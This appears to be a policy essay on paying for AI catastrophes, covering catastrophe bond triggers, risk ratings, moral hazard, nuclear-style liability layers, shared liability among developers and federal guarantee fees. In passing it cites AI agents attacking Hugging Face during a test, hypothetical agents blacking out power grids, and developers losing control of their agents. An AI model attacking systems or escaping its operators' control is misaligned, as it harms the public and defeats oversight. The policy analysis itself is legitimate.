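The contract could use a looser test of causation than the courts do. It could pay if D's agent issued the commands that shut down the grid, even if the attacker would probably have succeeded without it. Victims would then receive money in some cases where D owed them nothing, so D's premium would be higher. If E's agent had also taken part, the contract would need a rule for sharing the payment. Cyber insurers have a similar problem with attacks by governments, which their policies usually exclude. Pain found that investors worry about disputes over who was behind an attack.

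Any list of covered events will also leave something out. The pandemic bonds covered six groups of viruses, which happened to include coronaviruses. D might list attacks on power grids, hospitals and payment systems, and its model might then cause a disaster in some other way. A sponsor's-loss trigger can cover events that nobody predicted, unlike a measured-event trigger, which covers only what the contract describes.

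D also controls the evidence, which is a problem because D would have to show that its agent caused the blackout to collect on the bond, but would want to deny this in court. D might therefore delay reporting the event until the lawsuits were over. It might not even know what had happened. OpenAI, for example, learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, according to California's complaint.

The victims' trustee should therefore be able to start a claim without D's involvement, and an independent investigator should have a right to see D's logs. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British nonprofit launched in 2024, is a partial precedent. It classifies large cyber events by how far they spread and how much they cost. An equivalent body for AI would also have to decide whose model was involved.

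### Letting each developer write its own trigger

A regulator could let each developer choose its own trigger. Before selling a bond, the developer would describe the bad outcome it covered and set the threshold for payment. Independent auditors would rate the definition. If it was vague, investors would demand a higher return or refuse to buy the bond.

This approach uses what D knows about its own models, and D could update the trigger with each new bond. It would also force D to say publicly what it thinks could go wrong.

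Investors would probably demand a higher return if the trigger were vague, since they can't price a risk they don't understand. But they have no reason to object to a narrow trigger, because they lose money when the bond pays. Suppose a broad trigger covering all of event A costs D five times the 1% expected loss, or $25 million a year. D could instead cover only attacks that its agent starts without human instruction. If such attacks have a 0.1% chance of happening in a year, the same multiple gives an annual cost of $2.5 million. D would save $22.5 million a year and investors would have a safer bond, but the victims of the blackout would get nothing, because a user ordered the attack.

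An auditor could rate the narrow trigger poorly, but investors would still be willing to own the bond. Only a legal minimum would protect the victims, which again requires deciding what the trigger must cover. A separate definition for each developer would also make the bonds harder to compare. Pain describes customised policy wording as a major deterrent to investors in cyber bonds.

### Freezing the money until a court decides

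Reti and Weil suggest combining two triggers. A specified technical failure would move the investors' money into escrow, and victims would receive it after a court confirmed that the developer was liable.

A false alarm would then delay the return of investors' principal but not reduce it. The first stage would also stop the bond from maturing and returning the money to investors while the victims were still in court. It would add little other security, because a trust already holds the collateral.

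The disadvantage is that victims would wait as long as under a court-award trigger and have to pass an additional test. If the technical trigger detected 60% of events like A, and courts held D liable in 70% of those, the bond would pay in 42% of cases. Investors would also expect to be paid while their money was frozen. At a spread of 5%, five years of litigation would cost D $125 million, payable in advance.

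With a broader first stage, an unexpected kind of disaster could still reach the second stage. Any one of three events could freeze the money: the technical failure, an official investigation, or a lawsuit claiming more than $1 billion. To stop a weak lawsuit from tying up the bond for years, an independent panel could release the money if it found no sign of D's involvement within 90 days.

The contract could also pay 10% of the principal ($50 million) as soon as the investigator found that D's agent had taken part. Injured people could use the money for medical bills, but investors would demand a higher return because a court might later clear D.

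One reader of AI Frontiers objected that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts and nobody to measure anything. No bond could help after such a disaster. The courts would probably survive event B, but they would have to sort through up to a trillion dollars of claims, so an early payment would matter even more.

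## Whether priced cover makes developers safer

A good trigger gets money to the victims of event A quickly. Whether the bond also makes event A less likely depends mainly on whether D's premium falls when D becomes safer.

Suppose D buys full cover for event A at a fixed price of $100 million a year. D then pays the same whatever it does, and someone else pays the victims. A precaution that halves the chance of the event would be worth $50 million a year to D without cover, but is worth nothing to D with it, a problem known as moral hazard. If the premium follows the risk, halving the chance also halves the premium, so the precaution again saves D $50 million a year.

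| Yearly value of halving the chance | To society | To the developer, without cover | With cover at a fixed price | With cover priced at the expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D, event A, $10 billion of cover | $50 million | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| F, event A, $10 billion of cover | $50 million | $5 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| D, event B, $10 billion of cover on top of D's own assets | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million | $55 million |

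Accurately priced cover improves safety most at F, the smaller developer, with only $1 billion of assets, because the premium makes F pay in advance for harm it would otherwise ignore.

Cover causes moral hazard only when it pays for losses the developer would have borne itself. In the last row, the cover starts paying after D has lost everything, so D is no more careless than it would be without cover, even at a fixed price. A $500 million bond is also too small to make D much more careless about event A. If investors paid the first $500 million, halving the chance of A would still save D $47.5 million a year.

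A catastrophe bond's spread is usually fixed for its whole term, so D could dismiss half its safety staff the day after the sale and pay nothing extra for three years.

### The Catastrophic Risk Index

In their AI Frontiers article, Reti and Weil propose to tie the price to safety through a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of each developer's safety practices. Every developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that rose as its score got worse. They compare the index to a credit rating, which affects how cheaply a company can borrow. The surcharge would float, so D might have to pay more partway through the bond's term.

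Reti and Weil don't say how large the surcharge would be. They estimate that developers would pay 10% to 14% of the collateral a year, but that range reflects uncertainty about what investors would charge, not differences between developers. If the safest developer did pay 10% and the most dangerous 14%, the difference on a $500 million bond would be $20 million a year.

The discount would raise D's gain from halving the chance of event B from $50 million to $70 million, so D would still turn down the $200 million precaution. D would buy the precaution only if the same discount applied to a bond of at least $3.75 billion, and the bond would have to reach $11.25 billion for D's gain to match society's $500 million. If the five leading developers each had a separate $100 million bond, the discount would be worth only $4 million to each.

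Investors might not accept a 4-point difference. If they charged five times the expected loss, halving event B's chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would lower the spread by a quarter of a point, or $1.25 million a year on $500 million. If they considered two developers equally risky but the index set one's rate at 14% and the other's at 10%, they would buy only the notes paying 14%. A regulator could collect the surcharge itself, but that would be a tax on bad scores and wouldn't need a bond.

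The high prices that put developers off AI bonds also give them a stronger incentive to reduce risk, per dollar of cover, than fairly priced insurance would. When the premium is five times the expected loss, D saves $5 in premiums for every $1 it takes off the expected payout.

### How investors' beliefs set the yield

A simple model shows how D's safety could affect what it pays. An investor can put $1 into a safe asset that returns *r* dollars, or into D's bond, which returns *R* dollars unless it is triggered, in which case it returns nothing. The investor's satisfaction from *w* dollars is 1 − *e*^(−*aw*), where a larger *a* means a stronger dislike of risk, so losing everything gives a satisfaction of zero.

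Money will flow into the bond or out of it until both choices are equally attractive. If investors think the trigger has a probability of *p*, that happens when:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *e*^(−*aR*)) = 1 − *e*^(−*ar*)

Solving for the bond's return gives:

*R* = (1 ÷ *a*) × ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ (*e*^(−*ar*) − *p*)]

With a risk aversion of 1 and a safe return of 1.04, or 4%, a 2% chance of total loss makes *R* about 1.078, so D's bond has to yield 7.8%. At a 1% chance it has to yield 5.9%. Halving the perceived chance therefore saves D 1.9 points, or about $9.7 million a year on a $500 million bond. An investor who didn't mind risk would accept 6.1% at a 2% chance and 5.1% at a 1% chance. With a risk aversion of 2, the yields are 11.7% and 7.7%, and D saves about $20 million a year. With a risk aversion of 1, no yield is high enough for investors who put the chance of total loss at about 35% or more.

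The probability *p* comes from what investors believe about the system's overall effect on the world, measured in dollars. They expect an average effect of *μ*, and *s* measures how unsure they are. The bond pays out if the effect is as bad as a threshold *τ*, which is a negative number. If their beliefs follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly thicker tails than the normal one, then:

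*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^((*μ* − *τ*) ÷ *s*))

Suppose the bond pays out once D's system has done $10 billion of net harm, and investors expect $2 billion of net benefit. If *s* is about $3.1 billion, the chance of a payout is 2%. D can halve that chance by persuading investors to expect about $4.2 billion of net benefit, or by giving them enough information to reduce *s* to about $2.6 billion. So the yield falls as the expected effect improves. It also falls as uncertainty falls, unless the expected effect is already worse than the $10 billion threshold, in which case more certainty raises the yield. It is hard to imagine anyone releasing such a system, though.

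The result about uncertainty, which seems to show that openness is rewarded, assumes that disclosure makes investors more certain without making them more pessimistic. If a developer reveals that it has repeatedly lost control of its agents, investors will probably become both more certain and more pessimistic, and the yield could rise.

The bell curve is also a questionable choice. In the model, D can lower its yield by making its system more useful, because a higher average moves the whole curve away from the threshold. But a system that becomes better at medical research may be just as likely as before to black out a power grid. The model also leaves out the investors' other holdings, such as technology shares.

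Above all, D's costs depend on how likely investors believe a disaster is, and the true chance does not appear in the equations. D would save nothing by spending $5 million on a precaution that investors can't see, but it could save $9.7 million a year by spending the same amount on an audit that reassures them without making D any safer. The bond makes D safer only if investors' beliefs follow its actual safety fairly closely.

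### The record of cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would charge safer developers less. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them, much as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers.

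The cyber insurance market grew, but most insurers still base prices on a company's revenue and industry. They rely on long questionnaires instead of technical inspections, so a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) even if some of its old accounts lack it. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they raised premiums sharply. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better because there is little data on past harm, the technology changes quickly, and proper assessments are expensive. They conclude that governments should require audits, tests and incident reports directly.

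CSIS is similarly pessimistic about insurance for businesses that use AI. Insurers can't see which models a client runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist, so they can't price moral hazard. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify what clients say about their safeguards.

Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have started to solve this problem. Some now scan their clients' systems continuously, often with help from cloud providers, and insurers broadly agree on a few controls that every client must have. He also expects AI insurers to have an advantage over the first nuclear insurers because they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails.

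His second argument is that crude prices can still be useful. A premium based on a company's size rises as the company deploys more AI, so it discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't reflect how careful the company is. Negligence does little to discourage excessive activity. Strict liability is meant to correct that weakness, and a size-based premium would correct part of it. But revenue is a poor measure of dangerous activity at a frontier developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that brought in no revenue. A premium based on the computing power used in training and testing would reflect the risk more closely.

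Trout also cites nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right, despite having very little data. This is good evidence that underwriters can price a rare accident when their own money is at stake. It is weaker evidence that they can do so for AI, because a reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while D may replace its best model within months.

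An annual practice exercise might help insurers estimate losses from an AI disaster. Carpenter wants to copy one that the US Treasury runs for terrorism, in which it describes an imaginary attack and most insurers in its terrorism program must estimate their losses. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane crashing into data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole program costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Insurers would learn from an AI version how much a disaster might cost, but not how likely one is or whether D is safer than E, which they would need to know to offer a safety discount.

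Both sides of this debate agree that insurers can reduce liability without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the attacked company, because the findings might have proved negligence. The company then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Strict liability would remove much of the reason to withhold such findings. It might also improve research into precautions. Trout points out that under negligence, an insurer covering a whole industry could lose money by discovering a better precaution, since courts might then expect every client to use it.

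### Evidence from fuel tanks and oil wells

The best evidence that priced cover can reduce accidents comes from environmental liability. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examines leaks from underground fuel tanks. Michigan had paid for clean-ups from a state fund that did not charge riskier owners more. After it closed the fund to new claims, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged according to risk. Leaks became less frequent than in neighboring states that had kept their funds. This is close to the comparison that matters for D, because victims had some source of payment under both systems and the main change was who priced the risk.

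Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied what happened when Texas made oil and gas producers obtain outside financial backing for their environmental obligations. Environmental outcomes improved, partly because small producers with poor records left the business. Their exit agrees with Shavell's model of asset requirements, but D is far too rich to be driven out by a $500 million bond.

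In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) found that small companies multiplied in industries that exposed workers to long-term health hazards, a pattern consistent with larger firms moving dangerous work into companies with few assets to lose. A rule for AI would need to stop D from moving its riskiest tests into such companies.

Trout reviews less encouraging studies, in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies' environmental performance worse or improved it only slightly. He finds better results for rarer and more serious pollution, such as oil spills and leaking tanks, and concludes that insurance is most useful against catastrophes. But a leaking tank at a gas station is a small and common accident compared with event A. Insurers also have records of thousands of leaks and can check a tank's age and whether it has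 a double wall, but they know of no feature that predicts event B as reliably.

Evidence from car insurance suggests that monitoring, as well as price, affects safety. In one American study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. An insurer that monitored D's tests might have a similar effect, but an investor who only buys D's notes and waits three years for repayment would not.

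### A narrow mandate

Trout uses this evidence to compare two ways of making AI companies buy cover. A broad mandate would apply to many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million. He expects insurers would then sell small policies, exclude catastrophes where the law allowed it, and learn about the remaining risks only as claims came in. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives.

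He prefers a mandate limited to the few developers at the frontier and to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and captives would not count. An insurer with that much at stake would have to study the risk before any claims came in. People in the industry told him that insurers already pay far more attention to policies above roughly $100 million than to smaller ones. This partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff, since an insurer with five very large clients can examine each one more closely than a cyber insurer with thousands of clients can.

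Insurers told Trout that cover of a few hundred million dollars might cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year. He thinks they would probably refuse to sell cover above $500 million, so developers might have to insure one another or the government might have to force insurers to take part.

If the annual price of a $2 billion policy ranged from 6% of the cover for the safest developer to 10% for the least safe, the safest would pay $80 million a year less. Together with D's existing $50 million incentive, that would make $130 million, still less than the $200 million cost of the precaution against event B.

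An insurer can also refuse to cover D until D takes a particular precaution. If D could not legally release its model without cover, a refusal would cost D far more than any surcharge. But the insurer may have little reason to insist. With $2 billion at stake, it would save only $1 million a year in expected claims if D halved the chance of event B. The insurer would demand the precaution if it lost nothing by doing so, but probably not if D threatened to buy cover elsewhere.

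A bond gives its investors even less control. They can refuse to buy the notes or ask for a higher yield, but after the sale they usually can't inspect D's safeguards or change the terms. Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among the instruments for the largest AI risks, along with government backstops and special liability rules. Most of their report is about work that comes before pricing cover, such as collecting incident data, setting standards and accrediting auditors.

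Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers use safety test results instead of claims data to set prices. Past claims would go out of date too quickly, because the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They also want insurers to repeat the tests during the policy and help clients fix the problems they find. D's bondholders would need someone to do this testing and follow-up on their behalf.

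### Who would rate the developers?

Reti and Weil suggest building the Catastrophic Risk Index from the work of existing organizations. METR, Apollo Research and a British government institute test AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops methods for auditing frontier developers. An industry consortium or a standards body could combine their findings into one score.

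These organizations can find out whether D's model can break into a power grid's control system, and whether D's safeguards stop a skilled tester from making it try. Using the answers to estimate the annual chance of event B is much harder. Credit rating agencies can check their own ratings against defaults, because bonds with good ratings should default less often than bonds with bad ones. But five developers with D's level of risk would together cause event B about once every 200 years. If the index rated them in the wrong order, disasters would be too rare to reveal the mistake. Near misses would be more informative, if developers reported them.

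Raters would need a lot of private information to do better than guess. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) discusses California's SB 53, which makes large AI companies report their risks and safeguards. These reports are a useful start, but a rater would also want to see failed tests, internal warnings and the logs of models in use. In return for access, D might ask for a veto over what the rater published.

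A rater also has a reason to be lenient if the companies it rates pay its fees. Until about 1970, credit rating agencies sold their ratings to investors. They then began charging the companies they rated, and a company could switch to an agency that would rate it higher. Before the financial crisis of 2008, the agencies gave their highest grades to many mortgage securities that later collapsed. Standard & Poor's agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims that it had inflated ratings to win business.

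An AI rater paid by developers would face even more pressure. With only five clients, it could lose a fifth of its income if one left. It would also depend on them for access to their models, and its staff might depend on them for future jobs.

Charging investors instead also has drawbacks. Once the score was public, investors could use it without paying. Those who did pay might prefer harsh scores because these would entitle them to higher surcharges.

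People who propose ratings and insurance for AI may also profit from them. Reti is the chief executive of Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' *Daniel Reti*, and Trout's employer is in the AI insurance business. Contributors to the report by Trout and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, AVERI and several insurers, although they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Their expertise is hard to find elsewhere, which is a reason to disclose the conflicts of interest rather than ignore the advice.

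A regulator could reduce the conflict by choosing the rater. Developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and the regulator would assign them raters from an approved list and rotate the assignments. Raters could not sell consulting to the same developers or earn a bonus when a bond sold, and a second team would recheck some of their work. Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings after 2008, but the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted it.

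Experimental evidence supports this approach. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The rechecks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. Raters could likewise repeat a test of D's model, but they could not recheck an estimate that event B has a 0.1% chance of happening.

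Independent raters can also make honest mistakes, as the credit agencies did in part when they underestimated how many mortgages would default together. Their mistakes spread because many investors, and some regulations, relied on the ratings without further analysis. Investors in AI bonds would be tempted to do the same, since few of them could evaluate a frontier model. The yield on D's notes would then mostly reflect the index, so regulators should not treat it as an independent assessment.

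Making the rater buy some of the notes would give it only a very small stake in being right. If it held 1% of a $500 million bond, it would have $5 million at risk. At a 0.1% annual chance of event B, its expected loss would be $5,000 a year. Even if it knew the true chance was ten times higher, it would expect to lose only $50,000 a year, and a fee from D could easily be worth more than that.

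## Paying for losses beyond any single developer's means

Even if raters priced every bond correctly, D and its investors could cover only about a tenth of the losses from event B. The American nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when a severe reactor accident could have cost far more than any utility owned and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which arranges payers in layers, each of which starts paying when the one below reaches its limit. Most proposals for the largest AI losses borrow from this law.

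### How reactor operators pay for one another's accidents

The owner of each nuclear site buys $500 million of liability insurance from a pool of insurers. The average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all 95 large reactors in the scheme share the excess, wherever the accident happened. They pay the same amount for each reactor, up to about $158 million. These payments are called retrospective premiums, and the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the arrangement as industry self-insurance.

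| Who pays after a reactor accident | Maximum | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| All reactor owners, $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| All reactor owners, a 5% surcharge of $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
| The federal government, if Congress agrees | No fixed amount | |

The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for a nuclear accident at roughly the $16.3 billion that the industry and its insurers would pay. Above that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because of that promise.

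Reactor owners don't have to put the $158 million in escrow, because the statute, reproduced by OpenJurist, lets them defer most of the premium until damages exceed the site's insurance or appear "likely to exceed" it. This is much cheaper than setting the money aside, and payments can start before the courts finish, but victims depend on the other owners staying solvent. The law also limits each owner's payments to about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full sum would take more than six years to arrive.

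The only large test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Including legal costs, they eventually paid about $71 million of the $140 million available. The owners of other reactors paid nothing, so nobody knows how well their layer would work.

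A scheme of the same size would cover event A, but only 1.6% of event B.

### Is a cap on liability a subsidy?

In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argues for capping AI developers' liability too. He accepts that a cap seems to encourage carelessness, but points out that bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose. If the law set the cap well above a developer's assets and required it to insure the difference, the developer would have more at stake than it does now. Trout also thinks that insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited liability, and that a cap much above $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their work without making them more careful.

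The table tests this for event B. It assumes that D's premium equals the expected loss and falls when D becomes safer.

| Rule | D's expected cost per year | Yearly value to D of halving the chance | Expected cost per year left to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap and no insurance | $100 million | $50 million | $900 million |
| Cap of $16 billion, close to the nuclear one | $16 million | $8 million | $984 million |
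| Cap of $200 billion, with compulsory insurance above D's assets | $200 million | $100 million | $800 million |
| Cap of $400 billion, with compulsory insurance above D's assets | $400 million | $200 million | $600 million |

Copying the nuclear amount would make D much less careful than it is under ordinary liability. A $200 billion cap with insurance would double D's incentive, which supports the main part of Trout's argument, but D would buy the $200 million precaution only if the cap were above $400 billion. Trout offers the $200 billion as an example, not an estimate, and developers might well keep adding precautions as the cap rises above it. Sometimes the right response is also to scale back an activity, yet at a $200 billion cap D would still release the system that earns it $300 million a year and costs society $1 billion.

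Opponents of liability caps object that caps are subsidies, because victims or taxpayers pay for losses above the cap while the developer profits from the risk. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that public money should underwrite private technological risk unless the technology clearly produces public goods, as vaccines and renewable energy do. Trout answers that frontier AI may also bring large benefits that its developers can't charge for. However, the subsidies that Weil proposes would reward those benefits more directly than a cap would.

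Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue. This is weak evidence against the objection, because the government has never had to pay for a severe accident, and insurers of rare disasters usually make a profit until one happens.

A cap on liability is therefore reasonable only if the developer must also carry cover for losses greater than its own assets. If no insurer will sell the developer another $100 billion of cover, the cap merely benefits shareholders by protecting any future growth in the developer's assets from claims.

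### Making rivals pay

Other developers could pay for some of these losses. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe it caused, all the others should have to pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay claims against an insurer that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, under a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation similarly charges banks according to their risk.

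Friedman expects this to make rivals watch one another. If four other developers have $100 billion each, Event B would now take everything they own as well, so D's 0.1% risk costs each of them $100 million a year. Halving that risk is worth $50 million a year to each of the five companies, or $250 million in total. The five would now gain by jointly buying the $200 million precaution that D refused to buy alone. They would still not buy a $300 million precaution that halved the risk, although it would be worth $500 million to society.

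The companies might not buy even the cheaper one. If all five contribute $40 million, each gains $10 million. If one refuses, the other four must pay $50 million each and gain nothing. Every company would like to be the one that refuses, so the deal may collapse. Free riding is less of a problem for safety software that others can copy at almost no cost. Companies now have little reason to develop such tools for others, because they can't easily profit from them. Under shared liability, a developer that built one would want its rivals to use it.

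Companies outside the scheme would free-ride too. A developer that trained its models just below the legal threshold, or in a country that ignored American judgments, would benefit from the members' precautions without owing anything. Within the scheme, small members would shift costs onto large ones. F has only $1 billion, so it could contribute almost nothing after an accident at D, while the large developers would have to pay nearly the whole cost of an accident at F.

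Monitoring also requires competitors to talk to each other. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify which kinds of safety cooperation antitrust law permits. Friedman thinks genuine agreements on safety practices and outside audits would probably be lawful, because courts would weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models would be legally riskier, since it restricts what customers can buy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

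Friedman would write an antitrust exemption into the statute. The exemption should not cover agreements on prices, and a regulator should approve all other agreements, because five established companies might adopt "safety" standards that no newcomer could afford to meet. Independent inspectors could do the monitoring so that D wouldn't have to show its trade secrets to its rivals.

The fairness objection is harder to answer. Tsalidis' product liability bill would also let victims collect from several companies, but only those in the same AI value chain. Friedman's rule would charge a developer that had nothing to do with D's model. Reactor owners accept a similar burden, but theirs has a low limit, and they get a liability cap in return.

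Charging riskier developers more protects safer ones only when the losses to be shared are small. Event B leaves $900 billion unpaid after D has paid, so any rival with a share above about 11% would lose its whole $100 billion. Four rivals' shares would average 25%, so even a developer far safer than the rest could be ruined. Limiting each rival's payment to $50 billion would let careful companies survive, but it would halve what victims received from the rivals.

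Sharing the losses could also make D more careless. Friedman's main safeguard is an exhaustion threshold, under which the others pay nothing until D has paid everything it can, so D has as much to lose as before. He worries that this might destroy a company close to an important safety breakthrough, so he also considers a fixed threshold, leaving the decision to an official, and loans that D would have to repay. If rivals started paying after D's first $50 billion and were never repaid, halving the chance of event B would be worth only $25 million a year to D.

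Friedman adds in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that the scheme works with any underlying liability rule. But if the victims can't prove that D is liable, D's rivals owe nothing either, which would give the rivals a strong reason to help D fight the claims.

### An insurer that developers own

Friedman expects developers facing this bill to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. Many of the largest American law firms insure one another this way even though they compete for clients. A mutual collects premiums before an accident, so it can charge careless members more or refuse to cover them.

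For event A, pooling could save developers money. If five developers each put $10 billion in escrow, they tie up $50 billion. A mutual with $20 billion could pay for two such accidents in the same year. If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing one each year, three or more would happen in the same year only about once in 100,000 years. At the 8% cost of idle capital assumed earlier, each member would pay $320 million a year instead of $800 million. The saving shrinks if the same stolen technique or faulty cloud service could make several members' models fail together. For event B, the mutual's $20 billion would cover only 2% of the loss.

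Trout and colleagues also want a mutual to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Their main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reactor owners set up. Its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. According to Trout, when a utility once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer were dismissed as a result.

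The precedent is weaker than it looks because that mutual provides the insurance reactor owners need to clean up their own sites, while the $500 million for injured neighbors comes from the commercial insurers' pool. The institute's warnings were also effective because the regulator could close a plant. A mutual with five members would struggle to discipline one that paid a fifth of its premiums. If cover were compulsory, expelling a member would also shut a competitor out of the market and raise the antitrust problem again.

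In his 2025 article, Trout prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, to several competing ones. Competing insurers may underprice a risk to win customers, and they have less reason to pay for research that also helps their rivals.

Trout and colleagues combine these payers in a hypothetical "coverage tower" and describe its proportions as illustrative. Private insurance and industry money pay first, and the government pays the rest. CSIS reads the tower as roughly $500 million of private insurance followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $30 billion pool, the tower would cover event A without public money. In event B, the government would have to pay $969.5 billion, or 97% of the loss.

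If the government started paying at $30.5 billion while D still had most of its $100 billion, D would be better off than under ordinary liability. The government should therefore either make D pay first or charge D for the guarantee.

### Charging developers for a government guarantee

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes requiring every developer above a certain level of computing power to join a federal program and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would pay for disasters that private insurers can't cover.

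If D trains one large model a year, the right fee for the $900 billion it can't pay is $900 million, which D can afford. If the fee fell with the risk, halving the chance of event B would save D $450 million in fees and $50 million in expected liability, the full $500 million that the precaution is worth to society, so D would buy it. The government can create this incentive without waiting for an accident or finding anyone to sue.

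But someone has to estimate the risk. The government used to set reactor owners' fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so owners could lower their fee only by building a smaller plant. Trout instead proposes that a government agency estimate how much each kind of disaster would cost and survey experts, including developers, on how likely each one is.

The survey would reward honest answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An expert earns money if their answer is more common than the experts predicted.

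For example, a hundred experts have to say whether a new model has more than a 0.1% chance of causing event B in a year. All of them predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share:

Yes: ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.405

No: ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134

At $1,000 a point, everyone who said yes earns $405 and everyone who said no loses $134. (When predictions differ, the rule uses their geometric average. It also pays experts for predicting accurately.)

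Honest answers earn more because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result might expect 35% to say yes, but think her colleagues predict only 25%. She would then expect to earn $336 by honestly saying yes and to lose $143 by saying no. This incentive works only if she believes most of the others will be honest too.

D has a much stronger reason to lie. If its fee depended on the average of a hundred numerical estimates, D would save $9 million by answering zero instead of 0.1%. Trout suggests making the rewards far larger or excluding D's answer when calculating its fee. The second option would give D a reason to exaggerate its competitors' risks to raise their fees. He would therefore have independent experts make up the great majority of respondents and fine developers heavily for collusion.

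The rule also rewards sincere opinions even when they are wrong, so if most experts share the same mistaken view of event B, the fee will be wrong too. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

His fee could also fail to reflect some of D's precautions. He recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question covers any model trained with a given amount. A developer with excellent safeguards would then pay the same as a careless one of equal size, much as reactor owners did. The fee would reward D for the $200 million precaution only if the survey covered D's own systems specifically.

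Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a formula that favors projects with several supporters. The government adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to get the project's total budget. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This encourages developers to contribute to research that helps them all, but a company could cheat by splitting its contribution among friendly organizations.

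### The lesson of terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism without charging for it. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money. Destroyed property and lost lives account for only $56 billion of that, and much of the rest came from consumer fear and lost business. After the attacks, insurers quickly excluded terrorism from their policies. Lenders and aircraft financiers required terrorism cover, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly until the government intervened.

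The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back to terrorism coverage by committing the government to pay most of their losses from a very large attack. The government charges nothing in advance but can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policies. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. They fear a similar panic over AI, in which a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars.

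CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop before that happens but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would work out which losses businesses can't insure. Congress could then decide how much cover to provide above the layers that insurers and the industry pay for. CSIS prefers the nuclear model to the terrorism one because it leaves private companies with money at stake.

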